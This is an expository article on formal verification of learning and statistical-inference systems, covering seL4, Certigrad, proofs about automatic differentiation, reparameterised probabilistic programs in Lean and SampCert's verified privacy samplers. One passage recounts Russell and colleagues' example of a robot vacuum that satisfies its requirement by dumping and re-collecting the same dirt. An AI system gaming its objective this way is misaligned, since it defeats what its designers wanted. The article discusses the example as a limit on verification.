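# Formal verification of learning and statistical-inference systems: the added difficulties and whether they are fundamental

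## What it means to prove a learning system correct

Formal verification uses machine-checkable mathematical proof to show that a system meets a mathematically stated requirement. Engineers use it where failure is expensive or deadly, as in processor design and aircraft software. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) traces its principles to work by Robert Floyd, Tony Hoare and Peter Naur in the late 1960s, with a forerunner by Alan Turing in the late 1940s.

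Systems that learn from data or reason with probabilities came late to formal verification and fit it awkwardly. They draw random numbers, and their mathematics uses real numbers, most of which no computer can store exactly. Much of their behaviour comes from data rather than code, and they act in a world that their designers only partly know. The question is whether these difficulties are fundamental or just require a great deal of work.

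### A proof about ordinary software

A program can pass tests that run every one of its lines and still be wrong. Klein and colleagues' *seL4* (2009) gives an example in C that sets z to x/y if x < y and to y/x otherwise. Tests with (x, y) = (4, 2) and (8, 16) run both branches without trouble, but (−1, 0) causes a division by zero in one branch and (0, −1) causes one in the other. The error is easy to spot in a single line, but in ten thousand lines nobody can be sure of having tried every bad input, whereas a proof covers all inputs.

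The seL4 kernel is about that size, with 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. A kernel is the core of an operating system and runs with full control of the hardware, so one bug in it can do arbitrary damage. In 2009 Klein and colleagues finished a proof that seL4's C code always behaves as its specification requires. They needed a model, a specification and a checker.

The model is needed because a proof is about mathematical objects, and a running computer is not one. The team described mathematically what each C construct does, down to the layout of bytes in memory.

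A specification states mathematically what a system must do. The seL4 specification leaves open how the kernel does it. For instance, when the kernel has to choose which thread to run next, the specification allows any thread that is ready to run, and the C code chooses one using priorities and queues. To prove that the code satisfies the specification, the seL4 team found a relation R between states of the C program and states of the specification. They showed that whenever R(s, σ) holds and the program can step from s to s′, the specification allows a step from σ to some σ′ for which R(s′, σ′) holds. Therefore, if the two start in states related by R, the program will behave as the specification allows, however long it runs.

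The checker was Isabelle, a proof assistant. People or AI systems use a proof assistant to write programs, theorems and proofs, and the software checks each step. Other proof assistants include Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean. Only a small core of the software has to be correct for its results to be trustworthy, regardless of who wrote a proof or how. In *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), de Moura, Lean's chief architect, describes Lean as having a "small trusted kernel" and proofs that other programs can check independently.

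Matching seL4's C code to a detailed version of the specification exposed 160 bugs, of which testing and other analysis had found only 16. The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a departure from the specification in the verified code since 2009. Over the same years, people did find defects in the kernel's unverified parts, which makes it hard to attribute the verified code's record to luck or lack of use.

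The guarantee is still conditional. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions: the hardware works as modelled, the assembly code and the start-up code are correct, and no attached device overwrites the kernel's memory. The guarantee also covers only what the model includes. In August 2026 Proofcraft (2026), a company that extends the seL4 proofs, completed a proof that, on 64-bit Arm processors, the kernel stops applications from learning information without authorisation. The proof does not cover secrets that leak through the timing of operations, because the model does not include timing.

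### The program, the learning and the trained model

People wrote every line of seL4, but a learning system includes a model that a program produces from data. A proof about a learning system can be about any of three different things, which are easy to confuse. In a mail filter, for example, a learning algorithm A, which is an ordinary program, reads a set D of messages that people have marked as spam or not. It produces a trained model h = A(D), a fixed function that sorts new messages.

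One can prove that the program A is correct, meaning that for every data set D it computes what the mathematics of the method prescribes. Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, did this for Certigrad, a program that computes the gradients used to adjust a model during training. The same kind of proof applies to inference programs, which update probabilities from observations. For an exact inference program, the theorem is that its output equals the posterior, the distribution that probability theory prescribes given the observations.

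One can also prove something about the quality of what A will learn, before seeing any data. The usual form is a PAC bound ("probably approximately correct"):

$$\Pr_{D \sim P^m}\big[\mathrm{err}_P(A(D)) \le \varepsilon\big] \ge 1-\delta \quad \text{for every distribution } P.$$

Here D consists of m examples drawn independently from P, and err is the fraction of new cases from P that the model gets wrong. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the filter missorts at most a fraction ε of new mail.

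Alternatively, one can ignore training and prove that the single function h it produced gives an output h(x) that meets a requirement for every input x in some set X. For example, one could prove that this filter, with these weights, never discards a message from an address in the user's contacts.

None of these proofs can replace the others. A correct training program still produces a bad filter if people mislabelled the mail. A proof about the filter itself holds even if the program that trained it was full of bugs. A PAC bound allows errors on a fraction ε of the mail and doesn't identify which messages will be misclassified. Urban and Miné found that the large majority of formal methods for machine learning target trained neural networks, and they call training and data preparation "critical but often neglected". This is perhaps because a trained network is most like the fixed artefacts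 that verifiers are used to. A system that keeps learning in use is no longer fixed, and *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) points out that verification must then either allow for the learner's future changes or be repeated as it changes.

### If the environment satisfies φ

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) gives the general form of a verification theorem about an agent: "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ." In the seL4 theorem, φ includes working hardware, and ψ is that the kernel's behavior matches its specification. In a PAC bound, φ includes the assumption that the training examples and the new cases are drawn independently from the same distribution (i.i.d.). This assumption fails for a mail filter when spammers change their wording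 to get past it.

Russell and colleagues think a verified agent can still go wrong in two ways, because φ may be false or the requirement ψ may hold but not be what anyone wanted. In their example of the second, a robot vacuum cleaner is required to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its container, it can meet this requirement by dumping and cleaning up the same dirt over and over. A better requirement would concern the cleanliness of the floor. No proof could have caught the mistake, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to check ψ against.

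Ordinary software has both weaknesses. Russell and colleagues listed several difficulties that are sharper for learning systems:

- The correctness of traditional software refers to a fixed and known machine. An AI system, and a robot above all, works in an environment that its designer knows at best partly.
- Designers use learning because they lack that knowledge, and learning makes verification harder. PAC bounds exist mostly for i.i.d. data and for simple cases of learning by trial and error in which the agent observes everything relevant. Even there, meaningful guarantees take prohibitively many examples.
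- Underneath lies the standard problem of proving that the code correctly implements the learning algorithm at all.
- A system that rewrites itself raises a stranger problem. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot in the obvious way establish the accuracy of another like itself, on pain of inconsistency. Russell and colleagues left open whether there is a way round this.

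Seshia and colleagues make a stronger claim about the environment. Verifiers often assume that an unknown environment can do anything within broad limits, and prove the system safe regardless. For a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, they argue, it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables, and an environment with that much freedom would produce so many spurious failures that verification would be useless.

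Both groups suggest ways to get a theorem that is weaker than "the car is safe" but might be provable. Russell and colleagues mention proving only that an agent acts correctly given what it knows, which avoids modelling the real environment. Seshia and colleagues would have the system monitor its own assumptions while it runs.

### Aiken's proposal

The list by Russell and colleagues grew out of a conference held in Puerto Rico in January 2015 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research (Open Philanthropy), and the institute invited proposals. It chose 37 teams that July (Kumar 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). One of the projects came from Alex Aiken, a computer scientist at Stanford, with a recommended grant of $100,813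 (Future of Life Institute, *AI Researcher Alex Aiken*).

Aiken (2015), in *Verifying Deep Mathematical Properties of AI Systems*, argued from three expectations about AI software: it will be complex, it will depend on advanced mathematics for both its construction and its justification, and it will "degrade gracefully" in the presence of many programming errors. The argument relies heavily on the third, because graceful degradation makes bugs hard to find. A bug in a kernel tends to crash the machine, whereas a bug in a learning program may lower accuracy by a few points, and the developer cannot easily tell whether a mediocre result comes from a coding error, noisy data or a poor choice of model. Aiken concluded that such systems are "all but impossible to verify empirically", but that it would be possible, and desirable, to prove that the programs have the right mathematical properties.

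The first half of that conclusion is slightly overstated. A developer can catch errors by comparing a fast routine with a slow, simple one on a few inputs, if a simple version exists and someone thinks to compare them. The second half was a forecast, which Aiken proposed to support by building proved-correct versions of four inference algorithms for graphical models (networks of random variables that influence one another): Junction Tree, Gibbs sampling, Mean Field and Loopy Belief Propagation. Each has a very different notion of correctness and draws on a different area of mathematics. Junction Tree should return exact probabilities. Gibbs sampling produces random draws that need only follow the right distribution in the long run, so a theorem about its correctness has to be about limits.

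Aiken's claim is about the program. The institute's summary describes the aim as proving inference correct "with respect to the laws of probability", and a program can obey those laws while updating beliefs that were wrong to begin with. So the claim could be true and most of the difficulties listed by Russell and colleagues would remain.

### What would make a difficulty fundamental

"It can be proved" can fail in several ways, and the word "fundamental" tends to blur them.

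The plainest failure is when the required algorithm or proof does not exist. By Rice's theorem, no tool can decide for every program whether it is correct. Urban and Miné conclude that a tool must give up full automation, handle only some programs, or sometimes fail to confirm a correct one. Proof assistants give up full automation. But an undecidable class of questions can contain many whose answers are provable. For example, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will eventually stop, but Klein and colleagues proved that every call to the seL4 kernel does. Undecidability therefore limits automatic tools much more strictly than it limits what people can prove about a system they designed with proof in mind. A more serious problem would arise if a particular property that someone needs were true but had no proof.

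A difficulty can also be fundamental when an algorithm exists but its worst-case running time is impractically long. Suppose that checking a system means trying every setting of 100 on–off switches. There are 2¹⁰⁰ settings, about 10³⁰, and checking a billion per second would take some 40 trillion years. Faster computers would barely help. A cleverer method might make checking practical for the systems people actually build, since a worst-case result does not rule out that most cases of interest are easy.

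There is also a gap between what people want from a system and what they can state formally. Seshia and colleagues ask what the specification would be for the part of a car's software that tells humans from other objects. No one has a formula that picks out humans from pixels, and they suspect that writing a specification may be impossible for some tasks, namely those involving a version of the Turing test. They propose instead to specify that the whole car must keep a minimum distance from every object. That is much easier to write down, but the theorem then needs an assumption about what the sensors detect. The seL4 project calls it a "fundamental theoretical limit" that every proof rests on assumptions about the physical world, which people must check by other means. For example, a theorem about a program no longer applies if a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory. This limit is fundamental,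 but it also applies to systems that don't learn, and kernels have been verified despite it.

The labour of writing a proof can be enormous, but unlike these other difficulties it is finite. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, roughly 23 lines of proof for each line of C. Klein and colleagues expected that a similar kernel would take them 6 person-years the next time. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI would greatly reduce this labour, since it doesn't matter how often a language model produces nonsense if a checker rejects every invalid proof. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Less than three weeks later, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*,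 presented about 6.5 million lines of AI-written Lean proof about the code behind the messaging protocol Signal.

That proof depends on the specifications and the model of the processor's instructions, about 26,000 lines whose correctness Lean's checker cannot verify. People guided the AI agent that wrote the specifications. This guidance was warranted because *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents, found that machine translations of plain-language requirements into formal ones are mostly well-formed but often wrong in meaning.

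## Certigrad: proving that training code computes the right gradients

Aiken had forecast that people could prove that AI programs have the right mathematical properties. Certigrad tested this forecast on code for training models. Selsam and colleagues built it in Lean with a grant from the Future of Life Institute. They describe it as the first use of machine-checkable proof to develop a machine learning system.

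Certigrad's theorem is about gradients. A model has adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a loss, a score that is lower when the model does better. The gradient lists how fast the loss changes with each parameter. A training program computes the gradient, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times.

### Errors that look like bad luck

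A wrong gradient is the kind of bug Aiken had in mind, because it seldom crashes training and a poor result could have other causes. Selsam and colleagues cite a bug report about Theano, a machine learning library that was then almost ten years old. For one model, the loss kept diverging midway through training. The Theano team ran various experiments and compared other systems before agreeing that their own code was probably at fault. They still had not found the cause when the Certigrad paper appeared.

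The paper illustrates the problem with a sign error. Suppose x comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a program needs the average of log N(x; 0, 1), the log of the standard normal density at x. The log density is −½(x² + log 2π), and the average of x² is σ² + μ², so the answer is

$$-\tfrac12\left(\sigma^2+\mu^2+\log 2\pi\right).$$

For μ = σ = 1 this is −½(2 + 1.838), or about −1.919. A developer who mistakenly writes σ² − μ² gets −½(0 + 1.838), or about −0.919, which looks plausible. Testing the formula at μ = 0 would not reveal the error, because the faulty version gives the right answer there. But its derivative with respect to μ is +μ instead of −μ, so this term pushes the parameter in the wrong direction.

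A simulation would catch the mistake. The developer could draw many values of x, average the log densities and compare the average with the algebraic result. In the paper's scenario, the developer thinks of this only after ruling out many other explanations for a disappointing experiment, and then still has to find the wrong step in the algebra.

### A failed proof that contains the fix

A second example concerns the softplus function, log(1 + eˣ), and a developer who believes that its derivative is 1/(1 + eˣ). In Lean, the developer writes this formula as a program and states the theorem that, for every x, the program's output equals the derivative of softplus at x. The developer then has Lean expand the definitions and apply the standard rules of differentiation. What remains to prove is

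$$\frac{1}{1+e^x}=\frac{e^x}{1+e^x}.$$

This is false except at x = 0, where both sides equal ½. At x = π, the left side is about 0.041 and the right side is about 0.959. The proof cannot be completed, but the right side is the correct derivative, which Lean computed from the rules. Once the developer copies it into the program, the same proof script succeeds.

### Differentiating an average

Certigrad handles models that make random choices, which need more than the ordinary rules of differentiation. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) introduced a general way to describe such models. A stochastic computation graph is a network of steps without loops. Some nodes hold inputs and parameters, some compute a function of earlier nodes, and some draw a random value from a distribution that earlier nodes determine. The loss is the expected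 sum of the nodes that represent costs. In a variational autoencoder, for example, one network turns an image into the mean of a normal distribution, a random node draws a short code from that distribution, and another network tries to rebuild the image from the code. The cost measures how much the rebuilt image differs from the original.

A parameter can affect the expected cost by changing the cost of an outcome or by changing how likely the outcome is. Ordinary automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to a program step by step, accounts only for the change in cost. *ADEV* (Lew, Huot and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example. A coin lands heads with probability θ, and the cost is 0 for heads and −θ/2 for tails. The expected cost is (θ² − θ)/2, its derivative is θ − ½, and it is lowest at θ = ½. Automatic differentiation instead differentiates the cost in each branch, which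 gives 0 for heads and −½ for tails, for an average of −(1 − θ)/2. This is negative for every θ between 0 and 1, so training would push θ well past ½.

The correct formula has a second term, which multiplies the cost f by the derivative of the log probability p of the outcome:

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\,\mathbb{E}[f]=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}+f\,\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log p\right].$$

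For tails, log p is log(1 − θ), and the second term is θ/(2(1 − θ)). At θ = 0.8, tails gives −0.5 + 2 = 1.5 and heads gives 0. Tails comes up a fifth of the time, so the average is 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3, which is the true derivative, although no single flip gives that value. An estimate whose average is the true value is called unbiased. Schulman and colleagues proved on paper that a modified form of backpropagation, the usual method of working backwards from the cost to the parameters, gives unbiased estimates for every graph that meets certain differentiability conditions.

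### The specification

Certigrad's theorem makes this claim about a program. With details omitted, the specification is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{bprop}(g,\theta,X)\big]=\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{cost}(g,X)\big].$$

Here g is a graph, θ is a parameter, X is the list of values at the nodes in one random run, and bprop is the code that estimates the gradient. The left side is the code's average output, and the right side is the true gradient of the loss.

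To state this in Lean, Selsam and colleagues needed an object that they could both reason about and run. They defined a type for distributions, represented as random programs, with three ways to build one: draw from a basic distribution such as the normal, return a fixed value, or run one program and feed its result into another. The function E takes a program and a function f and returns the expected value of f, defined as an integral. The function run takes a program and a random number generator and returns a sample. For example, if a program draws x from the standard normal distribution and returns θ + x, E gives ∫ φ(x) f(θ + x) dx, where φ is the standard normal density, while run uses the generator to draw x and returns θ + x.

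The theorem is about E, but training uses run. The two correspond by construction, provided that each basic sampler follows the density paired with it. Certigrad's developers assumed this for the normal distribution. A faulty normal sampler would therefore make the training wrong without making the theorem false.

### What the proof exposed

The developers began proving as soon as they had drafted the specification, starting with a version of bprop that returned zero. Whenever the proof required the program to return a value with a particular expectation, they worked backwards to find the value and added the code for it. This gave them a correct but slow program, which handled one parameter at a time and stored no intermediate results. They then wrote a faster version and tried to prove it equivalent to the slow one. The new code was short and simple but contained two errors, one conceptual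 and one syntactic. The proof attempt exposed both and showed how to fix them. The paper doesn't compare this with testing, so good tests might also have found them.

The specification was wrong as well, because the equation above fails for some graphs. The final theorem has four conditions:

- The graph is well formed: for example, every node has its own identifier.
- The nodes that matter for the gradient are differentiable, whatever the random draws turn out to be.
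- Every function that the theorem integrates has an integral.
- Taking the derivative inside each integral gives the same result as taking it outside.

Schulman and colleagues note that the last condition can fail for step functions, and it is easy to overlook because the swap looks like routine algebra. Suppose the program returns 1 if θ + z ≤ 3 and 0 otherwise, where z is a standard normal draw. The expected value falls smoothly as θ grows, with slope about −0.399 at θ = 3. But for any fixed z, the output is flat in θ apart from one jump, so its slope is 0 almost everywhere, and averaging those slopes gives 0 instead of −0.399.

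Selsam and colleagues found the two conditions about integrals late because they had deliberately started from unsound axioms. They assumed the standard properties of the real numbers and integration instead of constructing them. This saves work but is risky, since Lean checks the steps of a proof but not its axioms. For example, the paper shows that assuming x/x = 1 without requiring x ≠ 0 gives 0 = 0 · (0/0) = (0 · 0)/0 = 0/0 = 1, from which anything follows. Certigrad's first axioms left out integrability conditions to keep the development simple. After completing the main proof, the team repaired the axioms and carried the missing conditions through to the theorem, without having to change the code.

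They concluded that a developer can get many of the benefits from an incomplete proof with imperfect axioms. That is plausible as practical advice, but they couldn't be sure that no bugs remained until they had finished the sound proof. They also reported that the method increased the workload substantially but made the work less mentally demanding.

The risk from hand-written axioms has since shrunk because Lean now has Mathlib, a large community library of proved mathematics. *Automatic Certified Differentiation in Lean* (Shahin, 2026) presents a command, built on Mathlib, that differentiates a function of one variable and returns the derivative, a condition under which it is valid, and a proof. For log(3/x), the derivative is equivalent to −1/x and the condition amounts to x ≠ 0. The command handled all 500 of Shahin's randomly generated test functions, and the proofs use only Lean's standard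 axioms.

One of those 500 proofs is worthless, however, because it assumes that a product containing the factor 84 + (−84) is nonzero, which is false for every x. Similarly, if a model doesn't meet all four of Certigrad's conditions, the theorem is still true but implies nothing about that model's gradients. Some of the conditions are undecidable, so no program can check them for every graph. Selsam and colleagues wrote a program that tries simple arguments, and it proved all the conditions for the variational autoencoder they went on to train. They expect most machine learning models to satisfy the conditions for similarly simple reasons. In this case, the only consequence of undecidability is that their program may sometimes fail to find a proof.

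### Running the verified code

The team trained the autoencoder on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, in both Certigrad and Google's TensorFlow. Both programs ran on two processor cores. The losses fell at the same rate, but Certigrad took 7% longer per epoch (one pass through the training data). The proofs add no work when the program runs, because Lean checks them once, during development. Most of the running time goes into multiplying matrices, for which Certigrad uses Eigen, an optimised C++ library.

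This shows that verified training code can be fast on one small model, but not how well the approach would work for large models on graphics processors. The matching loss curves are weak evidence that the gradients are right because, as the paper itself argues, gradient errors are hard to notice from a system's outward behavior. The theorem is stronger evidence, but it leaves several things unproved.

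The theorem is about exact real numbers, but the running program uses floating-point numbers, which are rounded. Strictly speaking, this invalidates the specification. Selsam and colleagues regarded rounding as a separate, well-understood class of error that others could rule out by proof. They also assumed that Eigen's routines compute the same functions as the matrix operations in the proof, and nobody verified the C++ code that connects Eigen to Lean.

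The theorem also doesn't imply that training reaches a good model. Training can settle on a poor solution even with exact gradients, and an unbiased estimate can vary so much that it is nearly useless. In the coin example at θ = 0.99, the estimated derivative is 0 in 99 flips out of 100 and about 49 in the remaining one. The average, 0.49, is correct, but training on individual flips would be erratic. Certigrad includes proved transformations that replace a model with an equivalent one whose estimates vary less. One of them, a reparameterisation, moves the parameters out of the random draw.

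### Later proofs, and functions with corners

*Verifying an Effect-Handler-Based Define-By-Run Reverse-Mode AD Library* (de Vilhena and Pottier, 2021) gives a machine-checked proof for a library that differentiates a program by monitoring it as it runs. Memory changes during execution, which complicates the proof.

George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, proved a general theorem about backpropagation through neural networks in Lean. Let G be a computation graph without random nodes, F the function it computes, and DF(x) the matrix of F's partial derivatives at x. For any weighting ȳ of the outputs,

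$$\mathrm{backprop}(G,x,\bar y)=DF(x)^{\top}\,\bar y.$$

The proof first establishes the algebraic identity ⟨forward(δx), ȳ⟩ = ⟨δx, backward(ȳ)⟩, where forward carries a small input change δx through the graph to the outputs, and backward carries ȳ from the outputs to the inputs. It then shows that the forward pass computes the true derivative, using a separate lemma for each operation. For Wx + b, the forward pass multiplies by W and the backward pass multiplies by its transpose. If the loss is the only output and ȳ = 1, backward(ȳ) is therefore the gradient. Because the lemmas combine, each new network doesn't need a new handwritten proof.

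The operations proved correct in TorchLean include matrix multiplication, convolution, softmax and basic attention. George and colleagues list complete GPT-style networks, random draws and GPU code among the gaps. TorchLean therefore handles many more operations than a single autoencoder needs, but lacks the random nodes that Certigrad was built to handle. For programs with random draws, Lew and colleagues proved on paper that their method gives unbiased derivative estimates for a rich programming language. Their type checker rejects programs that apply a step function where the method needs smoothness. The user must still check one condition for exchanging derivatives and integrals, although it always holds when the program draws only from finite sets of outcomes. *GradInf* (2026) continues this line of work with another soundness proof on paper.

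Many networks use ReLU, the function max(0, x), which has no derivative at 0. The theorem by George and colleagues applies to such a network only where no ReLU receives exactly 0. When a ReLU does receive 0, their program returns a fixed value by convention, which they do not claim is a derivative.

Setting a slope by convention where ReLU has no derivative can give a wrong gradient even when the whole function has one. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1. TensorFlow and PyTorch take the slope of ReLU at 0 to be 0, so at x = 0 they compute 0 + 0 = 0. No other choice works for all programs. If the slope of ReLU at 0 is set to c, the chain rule gives 2c for this function at x = 0, which is right only if c = ½. But ReLU(x) − ReLU(ReLU(x)) is always 0, and there the chain rule gives c − c², which is ¼ when c = ½.

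In *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2020) showed that the usual defence, that inputs hit a corner too rarely to matter, is incomplete. They constructed two continuous functions on an interval that each have a derivative almost everywhere, but whose composition has no derivative on a set covering half of the interval. They also proved that automatic differentiation is correct for almost all inputs if the function consists of sufficiently well-behaved pieces, as nearly all functions in deep learning do.

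A guarantee for "almost all" real numbers could still fail at every number a computer can store, since there are only finitely many of those. *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters* (Lee, Park and Aiken, 2023) gives a program for which automatic differentiation is wrong at all of them. It also proves that if every neuron in a network has its own bias, an adjustable constant added to its input, automatic differentiation gives the true derivative with respect to the parameters wherever one exists. Elsewhere it gives a Clarke subderivative, a value within the range of the slopes nearby. For such a network with a million ReLUs and 32-bit numbers, the paper's bound implies that at most about 0.02% of parameter settings lack a derivative. Convolutional layers usually share one bias among many outputs, so the guarantee doesn't cover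 them, though errors there are still rare. The proofs are not machine-checked and treat the arithmetic as exact, but they suggest that corners are a manageable problem for the networks people usually train.

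## Proving programs that draw random numbers

Certigrad's theorem is about the average output of a program that draws random numbers, but a proof assistant such as Lean does not allow functions that behave randomly. Suppose Lean had a function flip() that returned 0 or 1 at random. Since every expression in Lean equals itself, flip() − flip() = 0 would be a theorem, although two real coin flips differ half the time. A function's output in Lean therefore depends only on its input. To prove something about a random program, one must first represent the program as an object that is not random.

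A table of six probabilities can describe a program that rolls a die, but a table doesn't work for a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, because each single number has probability 0. Instead, we assign probabilities to sets of numbers, and the probability that the draw lands in a set is the set's total length. But some sets can't be given any length, even 0. In 1905 Giuseppe Vitali showed how to divide a circle of circumference 1 into an infinite sequence of pieces, each a rotated copy of the others. The pieces would all have the same length, so the circle's total length would be 0 if that length were 0 and infinite if it were positive.

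Measure theory avoids the contradiction by giving probabilities only to measurable sets, which include all intervals and all sets that can be built from them in a sequence of steps. A program's output must then be a measurable function of its random input: for every measurable set E of outputs, the inputs that lead to E must form a measurable set. Otherwise "the probability that the output is in E" has no meaning. Degenne (2025), in *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library*, points out that this condition holds automatically when there are finitely many inputs, as in a model that predicts tomorrow's weather from whether today's is good or bad. It can fail with continuous quantities. People usually don't mention the condition in proofs on paper, but Lean requires them to prove it.

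### One program, two representations

Tristan, Tassarotti and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of ML Systems via Reparameterization*, compare two ways of describing random programs in Lean. Their example is a Python program named "majority":

```
theta = uniform(0, 1)
X = bernoulli(theta)
return (theta, X)
```

The program draws a rate θ between 0 and 1, then sets X to 1 with probability θ and to 0 otherwise. θ is the rate at which a procedure selects people from a majority group, and X records whether it selects one particular member.

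The first representation is the Giry monad, in which a program denotes a distribution. It has two building blocks. The distribution ret(x) always gives x. The distribution bind(μ, f) describes drawing x from μ and then drawing from f(x), a second distribution that may depend on x. It gives an event A the probability

$$\mathrm{bind}(\mu,f)(A)=\int f(x)(A)\,d\mu(x).$$

When one step follows another, the probability of an outcome is therefore an integral. In the majority program, the probability that θ ≤ ½ and X = 1 is the integral of θ from 0 to ½, which is ⅛.

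A program in this form looks almost the same in Lean as in Python, and short programs are easy to combine into longer ones. Certigrad's distributions have the same structure. Lean often shortens a proof by executing part of a program, but it cannot execute an integral, which is a drawback of this form. Tristan and colleagues add that the style is unfamiliar to machine learning researchers, who rarely use it in their own proofs.

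Their alternative is reparameterisation, which turns the program into an ordinary function of random numbers supplied in advance. The majority program needs two, u₁ and u₂, both uniform between 0 and 1. It can set θ = u₁, and X = 1 if u₂ ≤ u₁ and 0 otherwise. This function is deterministic, so Lean can execute it. The probability of an event is the area of the set of points (u₁, u₂) in the unit square for which it happens. For θ ≤ ½ and X = 1, the set is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (½, 0) and (½, ½), whose area is again ⅛.

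θ and X must both use the same u₁. If the translation drew a fresh number for the rate inside X, X would no longer depend on the θ that the program returns, and the probability would be ½ × ½ = ¼.

Tristan and colleagues wrote a translator that does this automatically for a small language based on Pyro, a Python library for probabilistic programs. It counts the uniform numbers a program needs, replaces each random draw with a function that converts uniform numbers into draws from the right distribution, and writes the measurability proofs. The team proved by hand that each basic operation is measurable. Since applying one measurable function after another gives a measurable function, the translator can combine these proofs to cover a whole program. If a second program calls the first, it can reuse the proof.

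Loops are harder to translate because the translator has to determine how many random numbers to supply, and a loop that repeats until some random event occurs doesn't use a fixed number. Measure theory implies that a suitable function exists for a large class of programs, but the function may be much harder to understand than the original program. Tristan and colleagues suggest mixing the two representations. In a training loop, for example, one could reparameterise the gradient calculation inside each round and use the Giry monad only to join the rounds.

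The team also had to write about 2,500 lines of basic probability theory, because in 2020 Lean's library Mathlib covered measure theory but not probability. Later projects have less of this to write. Degenne contributed around 10,000 lines just on kernels, which are measurable functions from inputs to distributions, like the f in bind. Lean still treats a pair (x, y) followed by z as a different type of object from x followed by a pair (y, z), so a fact about combining three kernels that is trivial on paper needs extra conversions even to state.

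### A fairness proof with no integral in its main step

Tristan and colleagues used reparameterisation to prove that a statistical model satisfies a fairness requirement. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has a four-fifths rule: if a procedure selects members of a protected group at less than 4/5 of the majority's rate, this may be evidence of unlawful discrimination. A Bayesian test of the rule compares how well two models explain the data. One of them, the null model, is supposed to obey the rule. It extends the majority program by drawing a rate φ for the protected group uniformly between 0.8θ and 1, and then setting Y to 1 with probability φ. The theorem is

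$$0.8\cdot\Pr[X=1]\le\Pr[Y=1].$$

The paper calls this demographic parity, a term that more often means equal rates.

Let u₄ be the uniform number that decides Y, so that Y = 1 when u₄ ≤ φ. Define another variable, Y′, that uses the same u₄ but equals 1 when u₄ ≤ 0.8θ. For any fixed θ, Y′ is 1 with probability 0.8θ, which is 4/5 of the probability that X is 1. Because φ is at least 0.8θ, Y = 1 whenever Y′ = 1. Y is therefore at least as likely to be 1 as Y′ is, so the inequality holds for each θ and hence on average.

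Comparing Y′ with Y involves only an ordinary function and no probabilities. In the Giry monad, Y′ and Y would have separate distributions, and the proof would have to compare integrals.

This theorem is easy to confirm by hand. The average of θ is 0.5 and the average of φ is 0.7, so the inequality reduces to 0.4 ≤ 0.7. The case study supports the method, which would work just as well for a more complicated distribution of φ above 0.8θ. The null model meets the requirement even though its protected group has a higher average selection rate than the majority, which the designer of a fairness test may not have wanted. The proof doesn't cover the software that would compare the models with data, a comparison that requires conditioning.

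### SampCert: verified noise for private statistics

Tristan later became the principal developer of SampCert, a Lean library that Markus de Medeiros also develops. Its verified programs draw random noise for differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics about a group while revealing little about any one person in it.

Suppose the statistic is a count, which changes by at most 1 when one person joins or leaves the data. Before publishing it, a program M adds a random whole number k, chosen with probability proportional to e^(−ε|k|). This is the discrete Laplace distribution. Then, for any data sets D and D′ that differ by one person, and any set E of possible answers,

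$$\Pr[M(D)\in E]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in E].$$

With ε = 0.1, adding or removing one person makes no answer more than about 10.5% likelier.

The noise must have the right distribution for this to hold. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Verifying Exact Samplers for Continuous Distributions with a Discrete Program Logic* that designers usually prove privacy for exact arithmetic, and that floating-point rounding can then leak private information. SampCert avoids rounding by using only whole numbers. This also removes most of the measure theory from the description of its programs, since every set of whole numbers is measurable and the integral in bind becomes a sum.

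However, a computer's basic source of randomness is fair bits, and the Laplace distribution involves irrational probabilities such as e^(−½). A trick that goes back to John von Neumann solves this. To get an event with probability e^(−γ), where γ is a fraction between 0 and 1, flip a coin that lands heads with probability γ, then one with probability γ/2, then γ/3, and so on until the first tails. The chance of at least n heads is γⁿ/n!, so the chance that the number of heads is even is

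$$(1-\gamma)+\left(\frac{\gamma^2}{2!}-\frac{\gamma^3}{3!}\right)+\left(\frac{\gamma^4}{4!}-\frac{\gamma^5}{5!}\right)+\cdots=e^{-\gamma}.$$

For γ = ½ this is about 0.607. Every coin in the sequence has a rational probability, so a program can simulate it exactly using fair bits.

No fixed number of flips is always enough, so reparameterisation handles this kind of loop badly. SampCert defines the probability of each outcome as the limit of the probability that the loop has returned it within one round, two rounds and so on. A separate proof shows that the probabilities of all outcomes add up to 1, so the loop stops with probability 1.

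SampCert's other main sampler draws from the discrete Gaussian distribution, in which k has probability proportional to e^(−k²/2σ²). It follows an algorithm by Clément Canonne and colleagues that draws a candidate from the discrete Laplace distribution, accepts it with a suitable probability, and otherwise starts again. The algorithm is quick because, for large σ, it accepts about 76% of candidates and so needs about 1.3 on average.

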